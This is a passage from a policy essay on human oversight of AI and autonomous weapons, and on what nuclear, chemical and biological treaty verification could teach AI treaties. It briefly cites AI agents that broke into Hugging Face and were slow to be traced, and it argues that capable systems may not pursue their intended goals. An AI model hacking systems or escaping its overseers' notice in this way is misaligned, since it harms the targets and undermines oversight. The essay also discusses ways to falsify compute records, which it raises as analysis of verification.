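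The number of decisions also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that individual approval turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, and would reserve it for the cases with the most at stake. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Two people spending half an hour each on 1,000 targets would need 1,000 hours in total, or 125 eight-hour shifts, which a large army could staff. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The Pentagon could have hired many more reviewers and still kept most of that reduction in staff.

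Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public approves it. Armies could not debate secret weapons openly, but they could add a test to their legal reviews that gives operators realistic faults and counts how many they catch. If the operators caught almost none, the government could no longer present their approval as a safeguard.

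### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has already written some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. If a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training and authority.

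The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many cases one person may review. An employer could therefore give a trained recruiter 500 rejections to check in a morning and claim to comply, though a court might not consider this effective oversight. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military purposes, so it offers no direct model for weapons.

Nobody can yet judge the results of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

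### Whether the reasons for oversight would outlast better machines

Human oversight required only to catch machines' mistakes would catch fewer as machines improved. If the software in the earlier example proposed only two unlawful targets in 1,000, the officer would stop one unlawful attack and about 50 lawful ones. She might miss even that one unlawful attack, because a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people trust a machine's errors more when it is consistently accurate.

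Average accuracy leaves out some dangers, such as a fault in shared software that could misdirect thousands of weapons on the same day, where one tired officer may misjudge one target. Governments would also be assessing their own weapons, and would have good reason to exaggerate how well they worked. These are reasons to be slow to lift the requirement, but they still concern mistakes, and enough independent evidence could overcome them.

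People would still demand that somebody answer for a death, but that doesn't necessarily require a human to make each decision. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she did not intend, and a treaty could similarly make a named commander answerable for everything an autonomous weapon does. An operator who has ten seconds to approve a target he cannot check is a poor person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

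A named commander could pay compensation or go to prison, but he could not explain why the weapon had killed a particular man. If the state owes people reasons as well as someone to hold responsible, a human must have made the decision for reasons. This is a good argument for permanently requiring human decisions in criminal courts, which owe an explanation to the people they imprison. It is less persuasive in war, because armies have never owed enemy soldiers an explanation.

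The dignity argument also applies indefinitely, but following it could come to mean more civilian deaths than letting machines decide. If strikes approved by a human killed ten civilians per thousand strikes and autonomous strikes killed five, a permanent rule would mean five more deaths per thousand strikes, and people living nearby might reasonably prefer the machine. Supporters of the argument can reply that torture is wrong even when it would save lives, and that an army can always decide not to strike. If the figures were 100 and one, the logic would be the same, but far fewer people would accept that reply and governments would find the rule much harder to defend.

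Respecting dignity also requires the reviewer to consider the decision before signing off on it. Someone who looks at a name for 20 seconds has hardly considered whether that person should be killed. Because the dignity argument concerns decisions about people, it gives no reason to keep a human in permanent control of a missile interceptor or a power grid.

There is a further reason to oversee frontier AI, and it may grow stronger as systems improve. More capable systems are harder to check, and a system's skill does not show that it is pursuing the goals its developers intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so because they were good at hacking. People can want the ability to stop such systems without claiming that they would do the work better. This reason would stop applying only if people had a reliable way to know what a system would do when nobody was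 watching.

### Whether speed makes human control too costly

Some people object that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. The objection is convincing for missile defences, which the ICRC's proposals would allow to fire by themselves.

Buildings do not move, however, and the hurry at Minab came from the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first assault, according to Hindustan Times. Attackers may have good reason to hit many sites before the enemy can react, but staff can check fixed sites weeks before a war begins. Mobile targets are harder to check because a rocket launcher may drive away within ten minutes. For these, an officer could approve a brief search for launchers in a small area where she knows there are no civilians.

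Nuclear forces may face the greatest time pressure, yet the American, British, French and Chinese governments have all endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They evidently think a few minutes' delay is worth accepting when a mistake could destroy their own country. An army is less likely to accept delay when a mistake would mostly harm foreigners, so a binding rule is more useful in those cases but harder to obtain.

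Speed also makes it harder for a rule to last. A country might accept slower weapons as long as its rival did the same, and abandon them within weeks if the rival stopped. How long human control lasted would then depend partly on how easily states could leave the treaty.

### The 1995 extension and North Korea's exit

The treaties that ban biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines have no end date, but all three allow a party to withdraw, and several European governments recently withdrew from the landmine treaty. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was not permanent at first, because some governments were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons for ever. It provided that, 25 years after it entered into force in 1970, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

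In May 1995, at that conference in New York, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, governments without nuclear weapons got a stronger system of reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals, and a resolution supporting a Middle East zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. But they gave up their best means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty expire. The Middle East still has no such zone, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

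Governments could use the same method for human control over weapons, by accepting a rule for 25 years and then deciding whether to make it permanent. That might attract states that are unsure how the technology will develop. But an end date gives bargaining power to whichever side minds less if the treaty lapses. In 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the other states could ask for something in return. The military powers might be glad to see a rule on autonomous weapons lapse, which would give them the stronger bargaining position.

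The extension left the NPT's exit clause in place. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed it had to wait only one more day. Other governments disputed this because the treaty does not mention suspending a notice, and the parties have never agreed on North Korea's status. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

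An indefinite treaty therefore did not stop a determined government from leaving. But no other party withdrew in the following twenty years, though several could have built nuclear weapons. The three-month notice period was meant to give other states time to respond. It is short compared with the years a country needs to build a bomb secretly from nothing. An army that had prepared a software update beforehand might remove human approval from its drones in an afternoon, so even a year's notice would give its neighbours little protection.

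### What "permanent" can mean in law

International law offers several degrees of permanence.

| Form | Example | How a state can escape the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No end date, with a withdrawal clause | NPT | Three months' notice, with reasons |
| Protected for a long period | Ban on mining in Antarctica, in a 1991 protocol | Until 2048, only if all the states that run the Antarctic Treaty agree to change the ban |
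| No withdrawal clause | 1989 protocol abolishing the death penalty | It cannot, according to the UN Human Rights Committee |
| Peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override | Ban on torture | It cannot; only a later norm of the same rank can replace the rule |

In 1997 North Korea also tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party consented. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that states could not withdraw, because the rights belong to the people living in those states. North Korea is still a party but plainly does not respect those rights.

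The death penalty protocol is the closest model for a permanent rule on machines and killing. It limits a state's power to take life, and its preamble appeals to human dignity. It does not depend on how often courts convict the wrong person, so more accurate courts would not weaken it. About 90 states have joined, but the United States, China, Russia and India have not. The same four countries would probably stay out of a protocol on human control that states could not leave, at least at first.

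A peremptory norm of human control would bind those countries too, but it would exist only if the international community of states as a whole accepted that no state may depart from it. Governments are a long way from accepting this, since they cannot agree on whether the Geneva text creates any new duty.

Governments could also choose a different degree of permanence for each decision. A rule that exists because machines make mistakes, such as one requiring a doctor to confirm an AI's diagnosis, should have a review date and an agreed test for lifting it. A ban on letting machines decide to kill a person or launch a nuclear weapon could go into a separate protocol without a withdrawal clause. A government that later wanted to automate those decisions would then have to break the law instead of withdrawing with notice.

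## Nuclear, chemical and biological treaties and whether AI rules could be verified

Verification is meant to deny governments the advantage of breaking a treaty secretly, without the notice that withdrawal requires. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the US Senate in 1988 that inspectors need not catch every breach. He thought it was enough to detect a militarily significant one in time to respond, before the cheat gained anything by it. By that standard, the time a country needs to benefit from cheating matters as much as the chance of catching it. A secret bomb programme is therefore easier to police than a software update, which can give a country an advantage sooner.

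### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mining onwards. That spring, a group of American officials and scientists had concluded that inspections would not make it safe to leave nuclear plants in national hands, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the authority would license harmless work, search for secret plants and report violators for punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

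The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. It proposed that states ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

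Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. But even governments that sincerely wanted an agreement on AI could disagree about who should make concessions first. If a treaty capped new training runs but let everyone keep their existing models, American companies would keep the best ones. China would have to admit inspectors while the United States kept its lead, much as Baruch asked Moscow to do.

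### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was less ambitious. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations. Only these parties must open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

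The IAEA concentrates on nuclear material because a bomb is impossible without it and it is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Power stations typically need 3.5 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually 90 per cent or more. Raising that share is called enrichment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes it as the main barrier to making uranium for weapons, because the isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive.

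Nuclear inspectors check material much as auditors check a warehouse. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg at the end. If inspectors measure only 517 kg, the missing 3 kg may be a measurement error, plutonium stuck in the pipes or plutonium taken to make a bomb. Cameras and seals help inspectors decide which explanation is right.

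The IAEA sets its inspection goals using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fit in a coffee mug. Both amounts allow for losses during manufacture, so a bomb can contain less.

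Critics consider both IAEA thresholds far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to divide them by about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold to roughly 1 kg. If the critics are right, a country that diverted 7 kg would be below the IAEA's current threshold but might have enough plutonium for several bombs.

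Large plants are hard to monitor on either figure. If a reprocessing plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not then rule out the diversion of enough material for a small arsenal.

Physical traces can make up for some of this. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The discovery led to a dispute over inspections, during which North Korea first gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

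### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. They found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, both at secret sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

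The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors almost anywhere. In June that year, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep one team away from lorries carrying enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and in the following years the IAEA dismantled the programme.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives the IAEA more information about a country's whole nuclear industry. It also gives inspectors access at short notice, sometimes within two hours. They may collect dust from surfaces, which can contain particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. A state must agree to the protocol separately, and about 140 have done so.

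The nuclear powers have lighter duties. The UK government's (2018) protocol with the IAEA covers details such as the location and annual output of uranium mines, but only for mines that supply a country without nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear states have long resented this inequality. An AI treaty that inspected every country's data centres except those of the leading powers would cause the same resentment and miss most of the world's frontier AI.

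Iraq also shows that inspections can settle a question only for governments willing to believe the answer. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, but the United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

### Chemicals and the test of purpose

Armies have used chlorine to kill since 1915, but a treaty could hardly ban it, because waterworks use it to make water safe to drink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, solves this problem with the general purpose criterion. It counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. The treaty's definition, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also requires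 the types and quantities to be consistent with those purposes.

That addition gives inspectors something they can measure. *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's National Authority CWC, points out that the definition combines intent with an objective element. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas. The owner of a factory holding 500 tonnes of it may say it is for ink, but if the factory's ink sales account for only five tonnes, inspectors have reason to ask what the rest is for.

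The criterion also covers weapons that nobody had thought of when governments wrote the treaty. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not yet on the convention's lists of substances for declaration and inspection, but using it as a weapon was still illegal.

Purpose is harder to establish for AI. The same language model can help one chemist design a medicine and another a poison, and its size does not show which use its developer intended. A purpose test would work better for a narrow tool trained specifically to design nerve agents. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons follows this approach, since it prohibits a use and leaves the general model legal. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons relies on capability instead, partly because a state can always claim a harmless purpose.

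### Chemical inspections and the end of the declared stockpiles

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they have, along with factories that make certain chemicals. Inspectors then visit to check the declarations. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, covering over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These were cooperative visits, not searches for hidden weapons.

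Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero published in November 2026, welcomes a return to 241 industrial inspections a year. If there are still about 5,000 industrial sites and inspectors chose evenly among them, each would get a visit about once every 21 years. In practice, inspectors visit the riskier sites more often.

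Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" on the other's territory. The accused cannot simply refuse, although it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection they consider abusive. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will look foolish and may face a challenge in return. A right to inspect any data centre in the world might go unused for the same reasons.

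The Chemical Weapons Convention was most successful at eliminating weapons that governments admitted to having. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical munitions in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. According to the OPCW (2023), inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons from all the states that had declared them.

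The treaty has not ended the use of poison. Britain accuses Russia of the Salisbury attack and of using riot control agents in Ukraine, which the treaty prohibits as a method of warfare. Russia, which declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its stockpile, denies breaking the treaty. In its November statement, Britain called for the OPCW to identify those responsible in Ukraine and for the treaty's 2028 review conference to substantially reform inspections.

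### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW inspectors identified 26 problems with it and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the organization's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Some of the unresolved problems concern potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. President Bashar al-Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons. They attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018, and the United States answered both attacks with air strikes, according to Arms Control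 Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Russia used its veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible for such attacks. The convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

The new government let the inspectors in. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may be connected with chemical weapons. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 places, and that month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. But 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In October the Syrian foreign minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents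 to chemical weapons watchdog*.

In June Syria declared another production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. According to the United Nations transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs in August, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014.

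Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* argues that the 2013 process reduced international pressure on Assad but failed to establish the full scale of his programme. That is true, though Assad would have been more dangerous with another 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The inspectors also knew for years that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they had no access to the hidden sites until a government that wanted them to find the weapons let them in. Inspectors under an AI treaty could easily end up in the same position, able to tell that a country's list of data centres is incomplete but unable to find the missing one.

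### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Like the chemical treaty, it allows germs and toxins in types and quantities that suit peaceful purposes, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, mistakenly lists the convention among treaties with third-party verification.

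The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From the 1970s an organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this explanation plausible.

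Western governments learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years without opening Russia's military laboratories. The Soviet Union had cheated for well over a decade with almost no penalty.

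In the 1990s governments tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would require declarations and visits. Compliance is difficult to check because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a vial within days and destroy the evidence nearly as fast. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' trade secrets and biodefence work.

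Talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention resumed in a weaker form after 2022, when the parties created a working group that operates by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, describes the group's meeting in Geneva in August 2026. Delegates had agreed on about 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally, but on the first day some publicly objected to sentences they had already accepted in private. The American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and India wanted any checks to apply equally to every party. On verification, delegates were likely to agree at most to create another group to discuss it. One more session remains, on 7–11 December, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador, warned that the whole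 process risked "imploding" without agreement.

AI has made the gap more worrying. The group's Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened the August session by mentioning reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. But Guthrie notes that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Biological weapons can also infect the side that uses them, so armies had less reason to cheat than they would have with autonomous drones.

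### Chips are like uranium, but model weights are like germs

Frontier AI requires both the chips that train and run a model and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Chips and weights pose very different problems for an inspector.

| | Visibility | Scarcity | Ease of copying | Civilian demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium | Large plants are visible and leave traces; small ones can be hidden | Few countries can enrich | None | Very small at this level of enrichment |
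| Toxic chemicals | Ordinary factories; samples reveal what they made | Many ingredients are on general sale | None, but chemists can make more | Enormous |
| Pathogens | A small laboratory is enough | Many occur in nature | They reproduce | Large, in medicine and research |
| AI chips | Large clusters use as much power as a city; small ones fit in an office | A few companies make the best ones | Extremely difficult | Enormous and growing |
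| Model weights | None | Scarce only while the owner keeps them secret | A few hours | Enormous |

Chips are the best target for controls. Nearly all advanced ones come from a handful of factories, and the machines that print their finest patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But millions of people use chips legally every day, and hardly anyone has a civilian need for weapons-grade uranium. Finding such uranium in an undeclared building is therefore proof of a violation, while a thousand AI chips would probably just belong to a business.

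Model weights are even easier to smuggle than germs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips does little to stop its spread. A treaty that relied on counting chips would therefore have to catch violations before training finished, and would need strict rules on guarding the weights afterwards.

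A fixed limit on computing power would also go out of date much faster than the IAEA's assumption about how much plutonium a bomb requires. Critics complain that bomb designers can manage with less than the agency assumes, but that change took decades.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, from manufacture to disposal. New chips would be fairly easy to register because few companies make them. Chips already in use would be harder because governments would have to declare them, and Iraq's and Syria's initial weapons declarations both left out a lot. American prosecutors have already charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls, so even the United States, where the chips are designed, cannot locate all of them.

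Some of the technology for locating chips already exists. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that customers could install to show roughly where their chips were, based on how long signals take to reach its servers. The software is optional, and smugglers would not install it. A treaty would need a version that owners could not remove, but many governments would fear that Washington could use it to spy on them or switch off their chips.

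MIRI's draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. In practice, one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ training operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so a few hidden clusters of that size would hardly matter by Nitze's standard. A thousand chips would reach it in 29 days. They would use perhaps 1.5 megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory, so satellites could not identify them by their power supply or cooling equipment alone. Inspectors would have to find a site of that size within weeks, although training a model far beyond the limit would take many more chips or much more time.

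### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell a banned training run from permitted work. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would place permanent checks on chip use at declared sites. These checks are modeled on American meat inspection, in which a slaughterhouse may not operate without a government inspector present.

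*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines the records that operators might have to keep. A low-detail register would list each job, its model and project, its size, and whether it was training a model or running one. An operator who wanted to cheat could probably falsify this register, and could also split one job into many small ones. MIRI's draft requires declarations above 10²² operations, so the operator would have to disguise a run of 10²⁴ as more than a hundred separate jobs.

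A detailed register would be much harder to fake. The developer would save the training data, the settings, the random numbers it used and copies of the weights at regular intervals. An inspector could then repeat a segment of the training run and check that it produced the next saved weights, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100. An inspector who repeats 30 segments at random has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all the false ones, while using only 3 per cent of the original run's computing. If the developer has falsified just ten, that chance rises to about 74 per cent. Small falsifications would therefore often go undetected, although a developer who trained a banned model would usually have to hide much more than 1 per cent of the work.

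Repeating segments catches false entries but not jobs that the operator left out. To find those, inspectors could use an equivalent of nuclear accounting. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its register accounts for only 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 would be enough for about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of the limit in MIRI's draft, but the same gap every month for three months would exceed it. The operator could say that the chips were idle. Inspectors would need power readings or records from the chips to test that claim, because unused computing time leaves nothing behind to measure, unlike unused plutonium, which can still be weighed.

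*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to analyse, and that inspectors look for signs of tampering. It compares this with arms control inspections in which American and Russian officers counted the warheads on each other's missiles. The warheads were covered, so the officers could count them without learning their design. AI inspections would need a similar safeguard, because a company will not show a foreign official its weights and training methods, which are its most valuable secrets.

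Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. MIRI's draft suggests restricting the speed of connections between chips, because conventional training requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. It also suggests restricting numerical precision to separate AI from other work, such as climate modelling, which needs more exact arithmetic. Both ideas depend on how people train models today. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on chips spread over several countries, with slow connections between them. Modern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and improves based on its scores, also spends much of its time generating answers, so it can look like ordinary use from outside.

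The simplest way to verify compliance is to turn the chips off. MIRI's draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot otherwise get enough assurance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this would be easy to confirm, for example by stacking the chips on a table, away from the racks, cooling and cables they need. But it would also stop every legal service that ran on the chips, so a government would accept it only if it already thought the danger was extreme.

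Very few methods for verifying AI rules have been tested under realistic conditions. In 2023 the computer scientists Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud showed that a verifier could check which data had produced a model and catch a range of attempts to cheat, but they worked with language models far smaller than frontier systems. No government has announced letting a rival's inspectors monitor a frontier training run. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. Baker wants researchers to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. He also wants governments to set up an incomplete system early so that they can close its gaps quickly when they have the political will.

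That conclusion seems right for large training runs at known sites. It is less reassuring about hidden sites and copied weights, and it barely applies to failures like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself was slow to trace that attack to its agents, and a foreign inspector checking the number of operations in a training run would have had no reason to notice it.

### People who report violations

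Insiders have exposed programmes that inspectors missed. Pasechnik revealed the scale of the Soviet biological programme, and in 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed the enrichment plant at Natanz. A frontier training run involves many engineers, any of whom might know what the model is for. A treaty could require governments to protect employees who report violations, and an international body could offer them rewards and help them settle abroad. This would cost far less than monitoring every chip.

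Whistleblowing works better in some countries than in others. Researchers at American AI companies already resign and criticise their employers in the press. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret military project could expect a long prison sentence. A treaty that relied mainly on insiders would therefore be more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese, and the US Senate would surely notice this before ratifying it. Insiders may also come forward too late. Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years when Pasechnik defected, whereas a developer could finish a banned model in months.

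### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy in a weapon

A training run needs a building full of chips, but a weapon can become autonomous without any visible change. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, which summarises a Brookings Institution article, autonomy can be as simple as a sensor, some computing power and a mechanism that releases the weapon when the sensor detects something.

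Two drones can have the same airframe, warhead, camera, radio link and chip but differ in whether a human decides to attack. In one, the software recognises a tank, draws a box round it and waits for an operator to press a button. In the other, it attacks as soon as it has drawn the box. The difference may be a few lines of code, so an inspector could confirm that every drone in a warehouse waits for the button and still not know what software the army would install later.

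Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The fingerprint would show whether a drone still had the approved version on the day of a later visit, but inspectors could not visit thousands of drones at the front. Armies would also refuse to hand over the software, because an enemy who had it could learn how to hide from the drones.

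A weapon's hardware sometimes indicates whether a person could control it. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack reportedly had no antennas, so nobody could have been controlling them. A treaty could prohibit drones of that kind, and inspectors could check for antennas. But an antenna doesn't prove that a person is in control, since a drone with one can still attack without human approval. Armies facing heavy jamming also want weapons that work without a radio link, so many would oppose the ban. A limit on how long a weapon may search is somewhat easier to check, because inspectors can estimate its maximum flight time from its battery or fuel tank.

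States do test their own weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the American procedure, which includes a legal review, checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials before the armed forces use a weapon. Under the Pentagon's rules, a system should also finish an attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. The Pentagon can learn from these tests whether a weapon behaves as it should, but Russia learns only what the Pentagon chooses to disclose, and other governments might reasonably discount a favourable result.

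For these reasons, some researchers would check attacks afterwards instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record the evidence of human control over each attack, such as what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret but immediately publish a digital fingerprint of it. If somebody later questioned the attack, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint, so the army could not rewrite the record without being detected.

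Investigators could also use the logs to judge whether human approval was meaningful. If ten operators approved 6,000 strikes in an hour, each spent an average of six seconds on a strike. But an army could create a false record at the time of the attack, with an imaginary operator, and publish that record's fingerprint. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as radio intercepts, a captured drone or testimony from the unit. They might learn little from a captured drone if the army had encrypted its software. Russia apparently had not done so in the Zaporizhzhia attack.

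An investigation also comes too late for the people the weapon killed, and by Nitze's standard it may come too late to deny an army the benefit of cheating. A country that removed human approval from all its drones at the start of an invasion might win before anyone had read the logs. Records are more useful for judging particular strikes, if someone outside the army can see them. The Pentagon still has not published its Minab investigation, so a treaty that required logs would also have to settle who may demand them and what happens when a government refuses.

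## Whether to negotiate by consensus or without the states that object

Most governments at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, wanted to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the consensus rule let a few objectors stop them. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding. Supporters of a treaty can now keep working with the objectors or negotiate without them, and governments have tried both approaches with earlier weapons.

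### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

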